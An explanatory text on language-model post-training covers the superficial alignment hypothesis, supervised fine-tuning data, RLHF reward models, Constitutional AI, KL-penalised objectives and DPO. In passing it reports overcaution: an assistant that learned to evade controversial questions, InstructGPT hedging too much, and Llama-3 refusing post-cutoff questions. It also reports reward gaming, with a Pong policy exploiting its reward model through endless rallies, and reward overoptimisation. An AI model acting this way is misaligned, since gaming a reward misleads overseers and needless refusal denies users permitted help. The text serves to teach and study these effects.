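Competition mathematics is a harder test of the hypothesis than politeness, because a fluent wrong answer gets no credit. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 difficult questions with long worked solutions from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Accuracy rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and from 49.0% to 56.6% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Inserting the word "Wait" to keep the model from ending its reasoning too early raised the AIME score to 56.7%.

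An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the worked solutions correct. If the model had mainly been learning mathematics from them, that many errors should have seriously hurt its performance. Muennighoff and colleagues think that pretraining had already exposed the model to a lot of reasoning and that fine-tuning "just activates it". The examples seem to teach the habit of working at length, trying approaches and checking them.

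Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *LIMO*. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME problems after fine-tuning on 817 examples. They propose that the number of examples needed depends on how completely pretraining covered the subject and how clearly the examples show a way to use that knowledge, and that the difficulty of the task does not by itself set a minimum.

Muennighoff and colleagues started from a model that had already been post-trained, so their experiment can't show that pretraining alone supplied the ability. The small training sets were also heavily filtered. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used several existing models, including strong reasoning models, to discard the ones that were too easy. Results can also improve beyond those achieved with a thousand examples. A model of the same size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning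 samples scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, although its examples came from a different and stronger teacher model.

### The case against "superficial"

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether SFT can keep improving a model beyond a small set of examples. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to about 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, so each doubling multiplied it by about the same factor. It did not plateau early within the range they tested.

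They also sorted the models' wrong answers by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared within 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on how earlier studies measured success. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the second solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the first copy's in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%. A model can evidently sound like a good assistant while getting most of the problems wrong, and much of the evidence from LIMA and URIAL relies on preference scores of this kind.

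Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is an over-simplification at best, but they test a stronger version than Zhou and colleagues proposed, in which pretraining supplies knowledge "entirely" and a few examples bring performance to its maximum. Accuracy may also rise with more examples either because the model learns new reasoning or because it more reliably uses reasoning it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both explanations, and comparing each fine-tuned model with its base model's pass@k would have helped to separate them.

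Much of the dispute arose because nobody had precisely defined "knowledge", "capability" or "format", so each side could choose a definition that suited its results. In 2025, for example, Chen, Perin and colleagues defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can show after only its output layer is trained. By that definition, mathematical reasoning was not superficial.

### Measuring the change in bits

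Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length. Let T be a task, δ a target score on it and θ the weights of a pretrained model. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use those weights:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

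C(T_δ) is the same quantity for a program without access to the model. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds. One contains a prompt, another contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering, and the third contains a small set of extra weights to add to the network. They compressed the prompts and examples using the model's predictions. A passage with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so more probable text takes fewer bits. They did not count standard software libraries toward a program's length.

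They applied this to three open models taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. On GSM8K, the unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as 90 words of uncompressed English, raised OLMo3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised OLMo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

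Everything specific to the task fits in 151 kilobytes, while pretraining used terabytes of text, so it is very hard to maintain that adapting the model supplied most of what it needed to solve these problems. This result also reconciles much of the earlier evidence. A tiny program can greatly improve a model, while the last few points require far more information, so LIMA's success with 1,000 examples doesn't conflict with the rising curves that Raghavendra and colleagues found.

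The hypothesis has less support when the target is a model's best score. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the whole model, so the program was in effect replacing it. These program sizes are upper limits, so a shorter program may exist, but nobody has shown that the final improvement is superficial.

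The definition also doesn't specify how small a program must be, or how high it must score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold because they see no principled way to choose one. Without one, a claim about "many" tasks is difficult to refute. They also can't estimate C(T_δ), the program length without a model, so they can't measure how much information the model contributes.

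The measure also ignores computing time. A few lines of code could make a model attempt millions of problems, check its answers and train on the successes. That program would be short even if it gave the model new abilities, so a short program does not by itself prove that an ability was latent. The 151-kilobyte result is still valid, because the programs in the experiments did nothing so elaborate.

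After their developers' full post-training, OLMo3 7B and SmolLM3 scored almost as well with programs of about 10,000 bits as with longer ones. Before post-training, reaching the same performance had taken megabytes or gigabytes. This may be partly because both developers had included training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test.

### Choosing the examples

When fine-tuning is meant to change a model's style or format, the variety and quality of the examples matter more than their number. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on filtered Stack Exchange data and found that using sixteen times as many examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the responses. With 2,000 examples in each set, filtering out poor answers raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Training on Stack Exchange's varied questions also gave better results than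 training on wikiHow's, which all begin with "How to", though the two sites differ in other ways. Accuracy on a particular skill probably does improve with more examples of that skill, judging by the curves from Raghavendra and colleagues.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 1,000 reasoning examples from a pool of 59,000:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (competition problems) | Science questions |
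|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000, chosen at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000, chosen for variety alone | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the carefully selected set nearly matched training on the full pool, with under 2% of the computation. The differences look larger than they are in the AIME column, because each of the test's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, but the selected set also did better than the random and variety-only sets on the other two tests.

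The examples can come from people (as the InstructGPT demonstrations did), existing websites, or a stronger model. Text from websites costs little to collect, but it reflects the habits of each site's users. Zhou and colleagues had to pick Reddit answers by hand because Reddit users often reward jokes over helpful answers. Using a stronger model is the quickest way to get long worked solutions, but the model trained on them will tend to pick up the stronger model's style and mistakes along with its methods.

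The format of fine-tuning examples can suppress abilities as well as bring them out. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* cites tests in which fine-tuning Llama-13B on a large collection of conventional language tasks cut its score on a set of difficult reasoning problems from 36.9 to 2.8. The model probably learned from the collection's short answers to reply without working through the steps. If so, much of the ability was probably still there, and a prompt asking for the steps might have recovered some of it. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues report that as few as six examples can determine whether a model can produce text with a complex structure.

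### Examples with facts the model doesn't know

Suppose a training example pairs a question about where an obscure painter was born with a response that names a town. If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example makes it more likely to state facts it has learned. If it didn't, training can lower the loss by making the model memorise this one fact, or by making it more likely to name a plausible town whether or not it has learned the answer. The second change also affects answers about other painters, and is the sort that spreads to prompts the examples never covered. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on new knowledge can encourage hallucination, the confident statement of invented facts.

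Raghavendra and colleagues later saw a related problem. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They then fine-tuned the base model on the direct questions, with a description of the event and the answer as the response. Afterwards, the model correctly answered 65% of the direct questions but only 37% of the two-step ones. Invented details about the events were a major cause of its errors.

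A copy that the researchers had first fine-tuned on multi-step questions about older facts scored higher, at 81% and 55%, and invented less. Its score on the two-step questions rose to 71% when the researchers put the event in the prompt instead of training on it. The experiment supports Gekhman and colleagues' finding but doesn't directly repeat their test, because it didn't compare known and unknown facts within one training set.

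SFT is therefore a poor way to add facts. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) argues that learning new knowledge from small, specialised collections after pretraining is highly data-inefficient, and proposes using a model to expand such a collection into a larger, more varied one. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model retrieves a fact much more easily after seeing it stated in several ways.

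Developers can reduce the risk by asking the base model each factual question several times before training on it. If the model never answers correctly, they can drop the example, put the fact in the prompt, or write a response that admits to not knowing. Models can also overgeneralize from responses that admit to not knowing. Raghavendra and colleagues left Meta's own post-trained version of Llama-3 8B out of their experiment because it consistently refused to answer questions about events after its cutoff. When they tried to train the refusals away, its behaviour got worse in other respects.

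## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning needs good responses for the model to copy, and someone has to write or find them. People can often tell which of two attempts is better even when they couldn't produce a good one themselves. RLHF therefore trains the reward model on people's choices between attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of responses that the reward model scores highly more common. The method became practical for large neural networks in 2017, in work on simulated robots and video games where the policies could do nothing useful at the start.

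### Three processes at once

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the policy is doing. In a video game, the score can be the reward, but it is hard to write a formula for how well an egg has been scrambled. A person could watch and give the reward, but such policies practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people about less than 1% of the policy's interactions and trained a network to predict their judgments on the rest.

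Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in the simulated world, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. A program took pairs of clips from this behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and sent them to a person, who picked the better clip, declared a tie or said that the two were impossible to compare.
3. Supervised training adjusted the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

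Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. They had instructions to choose the clip "in which better things happen", with a line or two on what counted as better in each task. For the games, they first had to play for five minutes.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons also worked much better than one that learned from exact scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. On the games, neither was consistently better. Comparing clips worked better than comparing single frames, which would have required many more comparisons for the same result.

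### Turning choices into a number

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the sum over the clip is its total reward, R. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts two totals into the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / ( exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)) )

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A difference of 0 predicts an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning.

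Training minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and people's answers:

loss = −Σ [ μ_A · log P(A preferred to B) + μ_B · log P(B preferred to A) ]

If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. For a tie, both are one half, and the program discards pairs that the person couldn't compare. The loss is the same kind as in pretraining, but with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary.

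Suppose the reward model rates response A one point above response B. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with an effect about 2.7 times as strong. When people choose A in 73% of such cases, the two effects cancel out and the gap stays at one point.

The gap therefore reflects how reliably people prefer one option, which can differ from how much better they think it is. If 99 people in 100 slightly prefer A, the best-fitting gap is 4.6. If 60 in 100 strongly prefer A and the rest slightly prefer B, the gap is only 0.4. The reward model can't learn how strongly people feel because their answers don't record it.

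People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the right answer is obvious. Under the plain formula, one slip on a pair with a gap of 10 would add a loss of 10, enough to distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The prediction becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%, so the same slip adds a loss of only 3.

They normally trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show people, selecting from a large number of candidates the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. Disagreement was a crude measure of how useful a comparison would be, and on some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

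### What the comparisons built

Christiano and colleagues measured success on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the policy. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On all but one task, people's answers were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as answers computed from the true reward. They were clearly better on the remaining task, where the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, a useful intermediate goal.

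Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The policy learned a good deal on most games, but on Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it beat a standard algorithm that learned from the true score. Passing another car by random exploration is difficult, so that algorithm had little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards passing. Five thousand comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

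The best-known result comes from a task with no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time in the background. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

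The policy network began with random parameters, so the first comparisons were between clips of aimless movement. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this untrained network. Because the network had no pretraining, it had to learn the backflip from feedback and practice, and no prompt or number of samples could have produced one beforehand.

The 900 human comparisons hold about 900 bits, far too little to specify the robot's movements. They indicated which movements were better, and the robot found those movements by trial and error. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of program length doesn't account for cases like this, in which a small amount of information, combined with a lot of computation, produced an ability that had been absent. The small number of human judgments in RLHF therefore doesn't prove that it only selects abilities a language model already had.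 Better evidence for selection is that a base model can often produce the preferred kind of response before any feedback, whereas the untrained robot could not produce the preferred movements.

### Why the comparisons must follow the policy

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, but the results were poor. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

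The likely cause of this behavior is the choice of clips to compare, since the answers in that experiment came from the game's true reward and so contained no human error. An untrained Pong policy misses the ball most of the time, so early clips contain many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model can learn from them that missing is bad, but it gets little evidence that winning a point is better than just returning the ball. As the policy improved, it reached situations that no comparison covered, and the reward model's guesses about them went uncorrected. A new comparison between an endless rally and a won point would have provided evidence that winning the point is better.

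Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse than it is for most predictors. Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. A reward model can be accurate on the behaviour it was trained on and still give the policy the wrong rewards later. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, but less and less often. On the games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that recent behaviour counted for more.

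A language model's responses change during reinforcement learning. If people have compared only the short answers of an early version, the reward model has to extrapolate from those comparisons to score the long, heavily formatted answers of a later one. Developers can collect new comparisons of the current version's responses, or keep its responses close to the kind that people have already judged.

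### Comparing written responses

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. Their procedure, which became standard, began with supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations, so the model could already answer questions when the comparisons started. Most of the compared responses came from these fine-tuned models, and some came from later versions trained with reinforcement learning.

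About 40 contractors labelled responses to roughly 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeller read between 4 and 9 responses, rated each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so 4 responses give 6 and 9 give 36. Judging those 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72 responses instead of 9.

The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. In place of the output layer that gives a probability for every token, it had one that gives a single number for a prompt x and a complete response y. Its loss was

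loss(θ) = −( 1 / C(K, 2) ) · E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

Here r is the reward model's output, y_w is the response the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one, and C(K, 2) is the number of pairs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so if one response scores one point above another, labellers should prefer it 73% of the time. This reward model gives the whole response a single score, so it doesn't indicate which sentence made the response better or worse, whereas the robots' reward model scored each moment.

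Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through it. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so the model was trained on the same text up to eight times. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into a single training step prevented the overfitting and saved a lot of computation, since the model had to process each response only once.

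Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the reward model's loss would stay the same if it added five points to the score of every response to one prompt. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a tax question scores 1, that therefore doesn't mean that people would judge the poem to be better.

### How accurate a reward model can be

Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth, to see whether the models had learned more than the tastes of particular people. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy and those of labellers whose answers were in the training data with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

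The agreement rate limits how accurate any reward model could be, but the exact limit depends on how disagreement was spread across the pairs. If every pair were equally contentious, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that about 84% of labellers took the majority side on each pair, and a perfect reward model could match an individual labeller's choice 84% of the time. If labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, the best possible accuracy would be 72.6%. Both figures ignore ties. The reward models' accuracy may therefore have been close to the limit or about eleven points below it.

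The small drop on left-out labellers shows that the reward models mostly learned preferences the team shared. It is weak evidence about whether anyone else shares them, because all five groups had passed the same screening and worked under the same instructions.

### Who compares, under what instructions, on which prompts

Ouyang and colleagues hired their labellers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They tested how well candidates recognised sensitive content, how they responded to sensitive prompts, and how often their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a loose cut-off of 75% agreement. The researchers therefore selected labellers partly for agreeing with people at OpenAI. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

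Most comparisons had only one labeller each, because of cost, so a developer can't tell a careless mistake from a real difference of opinion. The reward model gives each response a single score, so if labellers are split 60 to 40 between two styles, the majority's style gets the higher score on every prompt of that kind. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that averaging labellers' preferences may be wrong in some cases, for example when a response mainly affects a minority group whose members judge it differently.

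The instructions given to labellers can affect their comparisons as much as the choice of labellers does. While collecting training comparisons for InstructGPT, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same labeller, comparing the same responses to a harmful request, could therefore rank a competent answer first under the training instructions and last under the evaluation instructions. InstructGPT followed most instructions, including ones that could lead to harm.

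Another instruction asked labellers to reward humility about what is uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The base model could presumably hedge too, since web text contains plenty of hedging. If the researchers are right, the instruction to labellers helped make hedging a default.

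The choice of prompts determines which kinds of request the reward model is trained on and where it has to extrapolate. About 80% of the training prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, and labellers wrote the rest. Among the customers' prompts, 46% asked the model to generate text such as a story, 12% were open questions and 4% asked for summaries. At least 96% of the data was in English. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. Labellers also had to infer each customer's intent from the prompt alone.

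Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to a particular group's preferences, and they don't claim that this group was the right one. A different group, set of instructions or mix of prompts could have produced a reward model that favoured different abilities in the same base model.

### Comparisons made by language models

Human labels used to be the only reliable source of comparisons for a reward model. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this quickly stopped being true as models improved, because text and judgments from models are far cheaper and easier to revise than those from people. By 2026, a developer could have a language model make many of the comparisons using written principles.

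In *Constitutional AI*, an early version of this approach, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human labels on harmfulness with about ten principles in plain English, which they called a constitution. They wanted to replace the labels for several reasons. It is hard to tell from tens of thousands of labels what a developer is training for, since nobody can read and summarise them all. Changing the goal meant collecting new labels. And the company's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, which taught an earlier assistant to evade controversial questions in general.

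Their method had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request, criticised its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrote it. In one example, the model first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. When asked what was harmful about this answer, it replied that breaking into the wifi was an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and it then rewrote the answer to advise against doing so. The model could already identify the harm when prompted, but by default it helped. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers made it more likely to object without the extra prompting.

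In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a model answered a multiple-choice question about which better followed a principle. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both these AI comparisons and human comparisons of helpfulness, so human judgments still set the standard for helpfulness.

To check that a model could make such judgments, the researchers tested models on 438 pairs of responses, many chosen to be subtle. Larger models did better, and so did models that reasoned in writing before choosing. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Later studies found that AI comparisons work about as well as human ones for training models to summarise and to hold helpful and harmless conversations, according to *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision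 with Recorded Derivations* (2026). Even with similar average performance, the two sources may disagree on individual pairs or make different mistakes.

The judging prompt can be very short. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) prints one that contains a user's prompt, two responses, a list of principles, and an instruction for the model to reply with only "A" or "B" to indicate which response is better overall. The answer has the same form as a human label, so the Bradley-Terry loss needs no change.

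Anthropic released a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). Unlike the previous version, which was a list of separate principles, the new one explains the reasons behind its principles, because Anthropic thinks a model that has learned the reasons will generalise better to new situations. Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. The announcement doesn't include the share of rankings that still come from people.

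Written principles change who makes the decisions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes versions in which the designers choose the principles, an outside body selected to be representative chooses them, or a language model extracts them from existing human labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that most people, if asked, will endorse an abstract principle such as "respect autonomy" without ever having thought about it, and that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" may get different levels of support.

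Even detailed principles don't settle how much each should count when they conflict. With ordinary comparisons, human or AI, the trade-offs end up in the reward model's parameters, where nobody can easily read them. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tried to make them explicit. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 separate items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. For their experiments, they had a model score responses on 89 of the items and also rank the responses overall. They then fitted the weights that best reproduced the rankings:

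reward = Σ (weight of item i) × (score on item i)

A developer can inspect these weights and change one without collecting new comparisons. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, three open models gave more conservative answers after training, including on topics left out of the training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, so a developer can use the method to adjust that trade-off but not to remove it.

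They also trained reward models on preference labels with a gender bias. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias. The weighted items reproduced much less of it, because a reward built from a fixed list of behaviours has fewer ways to express a preference that isn't on the list. In the main experiments, the model in training also scored the items and ranked the responses, so the starting weights reflected its interpretation of the constitution until someone changed them.

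## Training the model against the learned reward

A reward model lets developers train a language model on far more prompts than people could judge. Because the reward model's scores are sometimes wrong, developers also penalise the language model for moving away from the version they started with. The balance between reward and penalty largely determines which kinds of response become the default.

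### The objective

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximise

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here E means an average, x is a customer's prompt, y is a response to it from the policy π, and z is a passage of pretraining text. π_SFT is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from just after supervised fine-tuning.

The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the response.

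The second term is the KL penalty. If the policy gives a response ten times the probability that the reference model gives it, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so the response loses 0.046 points of reward. A response that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gains a little reward. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative, so the penalty is positive on average whenever the policy differs from the reference model.

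The third term, the pretraining mix, is ordinary next-token training on text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every response and set the weight γ to 27.8. They also trained versions without the mix, but the name InstructGPT normally refers to the versions with it.

The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the policy wrote responses to 512 prompts at a temperature of 1, and the reward model scored them. Another network, which started as a copy of the reward model, estimated how much reward to expect. PPO then made tokens more likely if they led to a better result than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one. It also removed the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round. Training used 256,000 responses, none written or judged by a person, to about 31,000 prompts, which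 works out at 500 rounds and about eight responses per prompt.

### The best possible policy

Without the pretraining mix, the policy that maximises the objective has a simple formula. For a given prompt, it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model and Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

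To see why, take logarithms and rearrange the formula to get the reward:

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the reference probabilities:

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so training can raise the total only by reducing the policy's KL divergence from π*. That divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals π*.

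Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the reference model gives four kinds of answer (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of answer | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 1 | 60% | 41.2% | 9.7% |
| Clear explanation | 3 | 10% | 50.7% | 88.7% |
| Another quiz question | 0 | 29.9% | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Clear explanation in verse | 3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

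At β = 1, the formula multiplies the four reference probabilities by e¹, e³, e⁰ and e³. The products are 1.631, 2.009, 0.299 and 0.020, and dividing each by their sum, 3.959, gives the percentages. Halving β squares the multipliers, so the same rewards have a much larger effect.

The reference model could already write the clear explanation, but did so in only one answer in ten. Training makes it the default. The explanation in verse earns the same reward but stays a hundred times rarer, because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Verse never makes up more than 1 in 101 answers, however small β becomes. So a high reward won't make a latent kind of response common if a more common kind earns just as much. A kind of answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Real networks give every possible text some probability, but it is often too small to matter.

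In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, and exp( r(y) / β ) is the evidence. If β is 1 and the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the best policy is the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. A developer could get the same distribution without training by sampling from the reference model and discarding each text with the probability that it is offensive.

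They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among several that tie. This happens even with a perfect reward model, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average reward. The penalty is therefore needed to preserve variety as well as to guard against the reward model's mistakes.

### Reaching the same target without a reward model

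Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims for the same policy but skips the reward model and the sampling. It relies on the rearranged formula, which expresses a response's reward through the policy's own probabilities. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out. The result is a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model:

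loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

As before, y_w is the response that people preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the Bradley-Terry function.

In the example, the clear explanation scores two points higher than the short sentence, so people should prefer it 88% of the time. At β = 1, the loss on those comparisons is lowest when the odds of the explanation against the short sentence have risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The odds then go from 1:6 to 1.23:1, the same ratio as in the table.

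DPO and reinforcement learning have the same target only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the comparisons cover the relevant responses. If the comparisons leave out a certain kind of response, DPO's training data contain no direct evidence about it, and training on other responses can still change its probability. Reinforcement learning at least scores responses sampled from the current policy, though the scores may be wrong.

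### How real training differs from the formula

With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the formula multiplies a response's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, for each extra point of reward. The best policy would therefore write almost nothing except the top-scoring responses. Training for 500 rounds is very unlikely to have come close to that, so how far the policy moved must have depended on the length of training as well as on β.

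Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found evidence for this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by varying the KL penalty and comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model. A larger penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve true quality at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to other training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites the finding when discussing the Bayesian result. It says the Bayesian result probably does not strictly hold when developers stop early instead of using a penalty, but the difference may not matter much in practice.

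Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the penalty mattered. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The two findings are compatible if every run in that comparison had the same length. A policy with no penalty would then have over-optimised the learned reward by the end, and stopping it earlier might have worked as well as adding a penalty.

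Training also depends on which responses the policy happens to generate. If a kind of response starts with a probability of one in a million on every prompt, it has about a 23% chance of appearing at least once in 256,000 samples. PPO can't reward a response that never appears, even if the formula would make it common. In the example, the clear explanation comes up a hundred times as often as the one in verse, so early updates would tend to favour the clear explanation more strongly. A run that stops early could therefore end with a ratio even higher than 100 to 1.

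The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the best policy with any setting of its parameters.

### What changed in InstructGPT

The InstructGPT results are from 2022 and are a poor guide to how good current models are, but they are still useful because Ouyang and colleagues compared the same base model with and without each stage of training.

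Labellers preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions and responses. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for a good prompt, and the comparison used the one that the reward model scored highest. Prompting therefore accounted for some of the difference between the models, and a longer search might have reduced it further. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning, in 73% of comparisons.

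InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarisation, where the response should use only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

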